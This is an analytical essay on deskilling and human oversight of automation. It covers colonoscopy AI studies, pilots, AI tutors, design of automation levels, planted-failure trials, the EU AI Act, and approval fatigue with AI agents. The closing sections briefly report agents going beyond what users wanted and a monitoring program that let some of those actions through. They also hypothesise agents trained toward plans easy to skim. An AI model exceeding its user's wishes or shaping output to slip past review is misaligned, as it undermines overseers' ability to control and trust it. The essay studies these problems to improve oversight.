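Experts may lose some skill when they rely on an aid, but the evidence is limited and mixed. In Poland, experienced doctors working without an AI aid found fewer precancerous growths after their clinics had started using one than before. Studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. The evidence is stronger that an aid can keep people from learning a skill, though this depends on what the aid does for them.

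### The argument from 1983

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is about the people who run industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to monitor the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation. By then something has usually gone wrong, so operators need more skill than usual, but the automation has taken away the daily practice that kept them skilled. Bainbridge expected formerly good operators to overcorrect, pushing the process too far one way and then the other. They might also be unable to tell whether the plant was malfunctioning or they had misjudged their own actions.

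She thought knowledge would fade too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing the result. The first automated plants could depend on operators who had once controlled them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. Her final irony is that the most reliable automation may require the most training, since its operators rarely practise.

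This is an argument from what psychologists knew about skill and memory. Bainbridge did not measure the same operators before and after automation.

### Decay, failure to learn and a change in attention

An expert may do badly without her aid because she has lost a skill, because she never learned it, or because she still has it but has stopped looking as carefully. Researchers would need different studies to detect each of these.

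| Effect | On the wing cover | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of a skill | After years with the marks, an experienced inspector has become worse at recognising porosity. | Test experts unaided before they get the aid and after long use, and compare them with experts who never had it. |
| Failure to acquire a skill | A new inspector who has always had the marks never learns to search a scan. | Train beginners with or without the aid, chosen at random, and test them all without it. |
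| Passing change in attention | An inspector used to the marks searches less carefully on a day when they are off. | Remove the aid and see whether performance recovers quickly without retraining. |

Poor performance when people return to manual work within a single session is therefore weak evidence that they have lost skill. The students were slow to resolve the air traffic conflicts their aid had missed, but they had used the aid for an hour and a half at most.

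### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an aid that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The aid switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

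The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compared about three months before the aid arrived with three months afterwards, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the aid.

| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the aid arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, aid off | 648 | 22.4% |
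| Afterwards, aid on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the aid, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Anyone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the aid had raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of such aids in this way, because the doctors in the unaided group were already used to one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used the aid before.

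The comparison over time was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap.

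Chance may also explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest rate at the start, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, 12.1 points, as we would expect if its earlier rate had been unusually high by chance. The rate for the five women in the study fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4. These groups are too small to tell us whether women are more affected, but a few doctors do account for much of the result.

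Even if the aid caused the fall, it probably didn't do so by leaving the doctors short of practice. They performed 648 unaided examinations after the aid arrived, not many fewer than the 795 before. It seems more likely that the aid changed how they looked. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when an aid was on, but it did not test whether they continued to do so in examinations without one.

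### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an aid, while they used it, and after it was removed. The main measure was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

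| Doctors | Before | With the aid | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using their aid on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

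This explanation is plausible, but the Norwegian study is not strong evidence that skill survives. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian study would also not have detected a tendency to miss polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

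Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched examinations at one Japanese hospital over three years and found no decline in detection without the aid. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. This result is harder to reconcile with a passing change in attention, because these doctors, like the Polish ones, worked with and without the aid during the same period. But this study wasn't randomised either, and three years of ordinary experience could have made up for some harm. The group writes in its *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of skill loss differ too much in length, population and method to support definite conclusions.

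The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. That study is a good reason to run randomised trials, as Budzyń and colleagues themselves recommend, but it doesn't establish that experts using such aids are getting worse.

### Which skills do pilots keep?

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with and without its automation. All had learned to fly by hand and to navigate by radio beacons. Only two still practised, at least sometimes, with the autopilot off and without the display that shows them how to steer. None still practised navigating by beacons alone.

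The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. While approaching the destination area, they strayed more than 300 feet from 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on and from 5 of 48 with the least automation, a difference that was not significant. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising a failed instrument when the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. When they navigated without the flight computer, they strayed from 5 of 32 altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.

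This matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills lasted well, but they had become worse at remembering procedures and doing mental calculations. Regulators make a similar distinction. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments.

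Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same 16 pilots, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts had wandered from the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 per cent with the least automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to have more problems with the cognitive tasks. Watching the automation attentively may therefore preserve some skills, but less able pilots may also find it harder to pay attention.

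For the wing cover, the robot already does the skilled work of moving the probe. Reading the scans is probably more like navigating than steering, so it may be the kind of skill that fades sooner.

### Learning with an aid

Experiments on learning can use random assignment and a final test without the aid, which makes them easier to interpret. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved results during practice by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. In an exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutoring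 group did about as well as the group without AI.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) studied people closer to experts in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. In a quiz afterwards, developers who had used an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those who had coded by hand scored 67. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster. Those who had asked it for explanations tended to score higher than those who had handed it the work, but they had chosen how to use it, so this doesn't prove that asking for explanations helps. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap between the developers who used the assistant and those who coded by hand would last.

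People can also learn from an aid. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes surgical training in which trainees stitched kidney wounds with a robot while an aid showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. In three tests without the guidance, they did better than a control group, and in the last they were ahead on six key measures. The trainees still had to make every stitch themselves when guided, whereas the ordinary chatbot could give a student the whole answer.

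The colonoscopy trials can't show whether trainee doctors lose skill when they rely on an aid. In the trials reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, trainees found more adenomas with an aid, but no trial tested them without it afterwards. A factory that gives new inspectors the marks from their first day might not know how well they inspect without them, since their results would look good as long as the aid was running.

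### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than a person can review them, so she starts to skim and approve them. She looks for evidence and solves problems herself less often, and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a bad plan. People who start out supervising agents may never gain that knowledge.

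They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired overseer who approves whatever reads well will reward agents for writing plans that are easy to skim, and those plans would make careful oversight even harder.

The premises have very different kinds of support.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions, and agree more with an answer they see before forming their own. | Experiments |
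| People who oversee agents struggle to stay engaged. | Self-report, mainly from software developers |
| Users hand over the demanding thinking they need to understand a situation. | Self-report |
| People who write essays with a language model show less connected brain activity. | An experiment with brain recordings |
| Training on poor approvals makes agents harder to oversee. | A hypothesis, with no direct measurement |

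The experiments show that people often oversee badly, but not that overseeing makes them worse at it over time, which is the central claim. The essay experiment measured brain activity, and less activity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost an ability. Self-report is weak evidence too, since the developers in METR's study believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

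Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real and makes the work harder to supervise. But their evidence that the effects are not modest is again self-reports and the brain recordings. A direct test would count how many planted errors people catch before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare the change with that of colleagues who did the same work themselves.

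The argument also conflates tiredness and loss of skill, which have different remedies. A break may restore an overseer's attention but won't bring back knowledge she has forgotten.

### Does it matter if nobody needs the skill again?

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that the Polish doctors may have been shifting their effort, and call this "skill reallocation". When an aid reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. On this view, losing a skill is dangerous only if people still need it when the aid is absent, working poorly or misleading.

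The principle seems right, but there is little sign in the Polish figures that the shift helped. Detection with the aid on was 25.3 per cent, no better than the 28.4 per cent before it was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. However, in examinations without the aid, the average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed (0.062 per examination before the aid was introduced and 0.063 after). The doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths, but there were too few advanced ones to be sure.

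The exception for a misleading aid also covers a lot of expert work. An inspector could probably forget how to calculate a flaw's area by hand without harm if the software does it reliably. But she needs to be able to read the side views even while the aid is working, because that is how she notices a flaw near the back wall that the aid has missed. An expert can safely let a skill go only if she doesn't use it to check the aid and somebody else can take over when the aid fails.

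### Can practice prevent the loss?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors spend periods doing routine work or simulation with the AI off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents regularly work unaided. These proposals are sensible, but none of the colonoscopy studies tested whether such practice preserves skill.

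Exposing people to an aid's mistakes during training may reduce a related problem, insufficient checking of its advice. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. For some of them, the aid occasionally gave wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. The experiment was small, and it did not test whether the training preserves existing skills.

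Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Failures confined to training largely avoid this problem, since they don't make the aid less reliable at work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing overseers by planting errors in an agent's everyday output, which carries more of that risk.

When experts regularly work unaided to stay in practice, some patients or parts go without the benefit of the aid. Suppose an inspector finds 90 per cent of flaws with the aid, 80 per cent without it if she is in practice, and 60 per cent without it if she isn't. Reading one part in ten unaided lowers her average detection rate by one percentage point while the aid is available, but raises it by 20 points when the aid is down. On these invented figures, she finds more flaws overall by practising if the aid is down for more than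 about 5 per cent of parts. The threshold is lower if practice also helps her catch the aid's mistakes.

Ultrasonic inspectors can practise more easily, because the robot's scans can be reread. An inspector could work through old scans of parts whose flaws have since been confirmed. No aircraft would depend on her answers, and she would learn immediately what she had missed, which she seldom does in her ordinary work.

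## How should a level of automation be chosen and tested for a task?

A design team should choose a level of automation for each stage of the work, judging each level first by how it affects the people who will use the aid. The team should then test its choice with those people, including on cases where the aid is wrong. Testing matters more than the initial choice because predictions about how people will work with an aid are often wrong.

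### Choosing a level, stage by stage

Parasuraman and colleagues published their four-stage model together with a procedure for using it:

1. Split the task into the four stages.
2. Propose a level of automation for each stage.
3. Predict how those levels would affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and change any level that would do harm.
4. Check how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost, and change the levels again if necessary.
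5. Repeat the checks on the new design.

Because of this order, a very accurate program can fail at step 3 if it would leave the operator unable to step in.

Suppose a factory proposes the profile (3, 2, 2, 3) for the wing cover. The robot scans the part, and the aid marks suspect areas. The software accepts or rejects any mark with a high confidence score and writes the report.

| Stage | Proposed level | Likely effect on the inspector | Reliability and cost of error | Level after the checks |
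|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 3 | She may not learn of gaps in the scan | A gap can hide a flaw | 3, with a map of what the probe covered |
| Analysing it | 2 | She may skim the unmarked areas | The aid misses flaws near the back wall | 2 |
| Choosing an action | 2 | She sees only doubtful marks and gets less practice | A wrong verdict goes straight into the report | 0 |
| Carrying it out | 3 | She types less | She can easily correct a wrong entry | 3 |

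The factory ends up with (3, 2, 0, 3). It keeps the robot and the automatic report, but gives up most of the time it hoped to save, because the inspector still reads the whole scan. For a cabin panel whose failure would endanger nobody, the same procedure could reasonably lead to automatic sentencing.

The procedure has no rule for how much extra workload is worth a given gain in awareness, so two teams could follow it and disagree. A 2003 design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, leaves less room for such trade-offs. It lets designers automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. Taken literally, the rule would forbid even the scanning robot, which reduces human involvement.

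Step 3 also relies on predictions that may be poor, so the right-hand column of the table is only a first guess. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber's criticism that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation.

### When does more automation pay?

For step 4, the team can turn the bet on a higher degree of automation into a limit on how often the aid may fail. If more automation gains *g* on each case where the aid works and loses *l* on each case where it fails, it pays on average only while the failure rate *p* satisfies

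*p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

As an invented example, suppose *g*, the value of the time saved on one routine part, is 1 and *l*, the loss from one failure, is 200. The break-even failure rate is then 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. Over 1,000 parts, an aid that fails twice gains 998 and loses 400, so the factory is better off. An aid that fails ten times gains 990 and loses 2,000, so the factory is worse off.

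The answer depends heavily on *l*, which is usually a guess. If *l* is really 2,000, the break-even rate drops to 0.05 per cent. The formula also holds *l* fixed, although *l* depends on how many of the aid's failures the inspector catches. Long use of a reliable aid may make her catch fewer, so a better aid could lower *p* but raise *l*.

Failures may also come in clusters. If somebody enters a wrong setting, it could spoil every scan until a colleague notices, and an average failure rate measured over a month without such an error would not reflect this risk.

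The most serious problem with using an average is that enough saved minutes can offset the loss of an aircraft, even though the factory gains the time and passengers bear the risk. Where errors could kill people, a team should first set a limit on the risk and then compare savings only among the designs that meet it.

### Listing what could go wrong

To estimate these costs, a team needs to know which failures are possible. Engineers often use a *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which specialists go through a task step by step and write down how each step could fail, why, what would follow and what might prevent it. Bertović ran six of these with the Swedish and Finnish companies that plan to bury spent nuclear fuel in sealed canisters, which nobody can inspect again once they are in place.

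Four or five specialists spent a day or a day and a half on each inspection method. They were developing the methods and were not certified inspectors. Five of the analyses concerned reading the data, and one concerned collecting ultrasonic data. Together the specialists identified 90 ways reading the data could fail and 68 ways collecting it could fail.

They rated the risks on three-point scales for how likely an error was, how serious its effects would be, and how likely it was to escape later checks. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority of up to 27. The highest priorities went to three parts of reading the data:

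- finding signals;
- telling flaws from harmless echoes caused by the part's shape;
- measuring the flaws.

The specialists typically saw finding signals as the riskiest step in ultrasonic, X-ray and camera inspection. For eddy-current testing, where software already found and measured flaws, they worried more about misjudging what a signal was.

Collecting ultrasonic data was the mechanised part of the job, but it still depended on someone reading data well. The top risks included placing the probe wrongly and misreading the sensitivity check, a scan of a reference block with known flaws that shows whether the equipment is set correctly.

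These rankings are the opinions of people who were still building the methods, and multiplying the scores can mislead. An improbable but serious error that nobody would detect scores 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. A frequent error that only causes delays and that a later quality check would catch scores 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. For a canister that has to last 100,000 years, the first error is surely worse. The method can also miss dangerous combinations of failures because it is applied to one failure at a time.

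The specialists suggested many safeguards. A shorter account of the study, *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT* (2018), discusses how three of the main ones could create new risks:

- **Better instructions.** Adding more and more rules tends to make people break them routinely. An earlier research programme had found that inspectors applied the same procedure differently and didn't always read all of it.
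- **A second inspector.** This can lead to social loafing. In small companies the two will probably know each other, which makes independent readings hard to arrange.
- **Automatic detection.** Inspectors may become complacent about checking the software.

Bertović's later experiments supported her concern about automatic detection but not her concern about second inspectors. Her list of new risks was therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the results.

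Some of the other proposals seem to carry less risk, such as a bar-code reader that stops people from choosing the wrong equipment and an alarm for uninspected areas. A similar alarm for areas the probe hasn't covered could have revealed the gap that hid a defect in Tunukovic and colleagues' second panel.

### Testing the choice with people

American nuclear plants have a well-developed way of testing how work is divided between people and automation. *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) describes how teams analyse what the work demands, compare ways of dividing it, and try these out with people in a simulator. Kovesdi calls such simulator tests the "gold standard". For one safety upgrade, a team mapped the decisions operators make when the plant is disturbed, then used the map to set criteria for judging how well operators performed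 the manual actions the upgrade affected. Setting criteria in advance makes it harder for a team to excuse a design it has already paid for.

A sound trial of the ultrasonic aid would have the following features.

| Feature | On the wing cover | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | Working inspectors with their usual equipment and time | Applying students' results to experts |
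| Realistic rarity | Nearly all areas are sound | Testing people who expect a flaw in every scan |
| Planted aid failures | The team removes some correct marks, adds false ones and changes some sizes | Learning nothing about what happens when the aid is wrong |
| Three comparisons | Inspector alone, aid alone, and both together on comparable parts | Taking augmentation for complementarity |
| Known answers | The team cuts parts open or uses a second test method | Scoring people against somebody else's errors |

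When the aid is tested alone, it should use the settings it would have if nobody checked its output, since a threshold set for use with an inspector may raise too many false alarms. Switching the aid off without warning in one session is also worthwhile, to measure how well inspectors perform when they return to manual work.

Planting failures in a test lets a team observe enough of them with fewer cases, but it also makes them unrealistically common. Suppose one area in 100 contains a flaw and the aid misses 5 per cent of flaws. Inspectors would then encounter one miss in every 2,000 areas, so the team would need 120,000 areas to observe 60 misses. If the team hid the aid's marks on half of the flaws, 12,000 areas would be enough, but the aid would appear to miss flaws ten times as often as usual. The inspectors would probably notice and become more careful.

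One compromise is to spread the planted failures over many people and several months. If thirty inspectors each get two, the team would have 60 results, half of them responses to a first failure after a long run of correct output. If the team plants failures in live work, a colleague outside the trial has to keep the aid's real output and correct the record before any part leaves the factory.

### What 60 successes can prove

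Suppose the inspectors catch all 60 planted failures. They might still miss some in future, because even people who occasionally miss a failure can get through 60 by luck. If their true miss rate is *m* and the results are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* failures is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5 per cent:

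(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so

*m* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 60 failures and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/60, or 5 per cent. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the inspectors would have to catch about 300 failures without a miss. A single miss among the 60 raises the limit to about 8 per cent.

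The rule applies to aids too. The combined system in Tunukovic and colleagues' trial found all 36 defects, but a system that misses 8 per cent of such defects would still find all 36 about one time in 20.

Whether a limit of 5 per cent is good enough depends on how often the aid fails. If the aid misses 5 per cent of flaws and the inspector misses at most 5 per cent of those, no more than one flaw in 400 gets past both. But this assumes that she would catch real failures as easily as planted ones. If the team planted failures by hiding the marks on flaws that the aid had found, they are probably too easy, because the flaws that the aid misses may also be hard for the inspector to see. The team should include some flaws that the aid actually missed.

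Independence matters as well. If one inspector supplied all 60 results, they would say a lot about her and little about her colleagues.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain systems as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

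- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system.

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

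None of this applies yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover. Aviation has its own safety rules, and the EU has to add the Act's requirements to them separately, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply directly to the ultrasonic aid.

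Warnings and training don't reliably prevent automation bias. An inspector who knows about this bias can still pass a delamination that the aid left unmarked. A provider could therefore appear to meet much of Article 14 with a manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, without reliably preventing such errors.

### Can people do what the law expects?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms in government. He concluded in 2022 that, according to the evidence, people often can't do what these policies expect of them. He argued that such policies do harm because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) adds that oversight is also difficult because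 overseers have many cases to review and little time.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the objection to the phrase "human in the loop", which they think reassures people without specifying what the human does. They also point out that the law can create an incentive to add a token human. EU data protection rules give people special rights over decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person may take a system outside those rules.

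One response to the evidence is to call for better rules. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* concludes from an experiment that the Act should require tests of human oversight. In the experiment, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. Green similarly proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the case for public approval.

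Another reply is that oversight depends on design. The blood-bank technologists whose program criticised their work made fewer errors than those without it, even on a case the program was not competent to handle. A person with authority to reverse a decision can also help someone who appeals against it, even if she would not have spotted the error herself.

Green's objection is convincing against rules that treat a person's presence as a safeguard in itself. It is much weaker against a rule that requires a trial with planted failures, because such a trial would expose overseers who can't do the job.

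### Approval prompts for AI agents

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who face these prompts repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93 per cent of the prompts.

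That figure doesn't prove that users were careless. If 93 per cent of the requests were harmless, careful users would have approved the same share. To tell whether users were checking requests or approving them out of habit, we would need to know how many of the harmful ones they refused.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The study doesn't show whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes this way.

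A company can also have another program judge the requests. Anthropic built one that let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Mitchell and colleagues would reduce the number of prompts for approval. Developers could decide in advance what an agent may do without asking, group related actions so that the user reviews them together, and use software for checks that need no judgement. Mitchell and colleagues also want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved. At present the overseer is often the user, who wants the task finished.

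They also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. A factory could likewise track how long its inspectors spend on each wing cover. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the records to judge employees. The numbers are also ambiguous, because an inspector who reads faster may have become either careless or better at the job. Checking whether the inspector catches planted failures could help distinguish the two.
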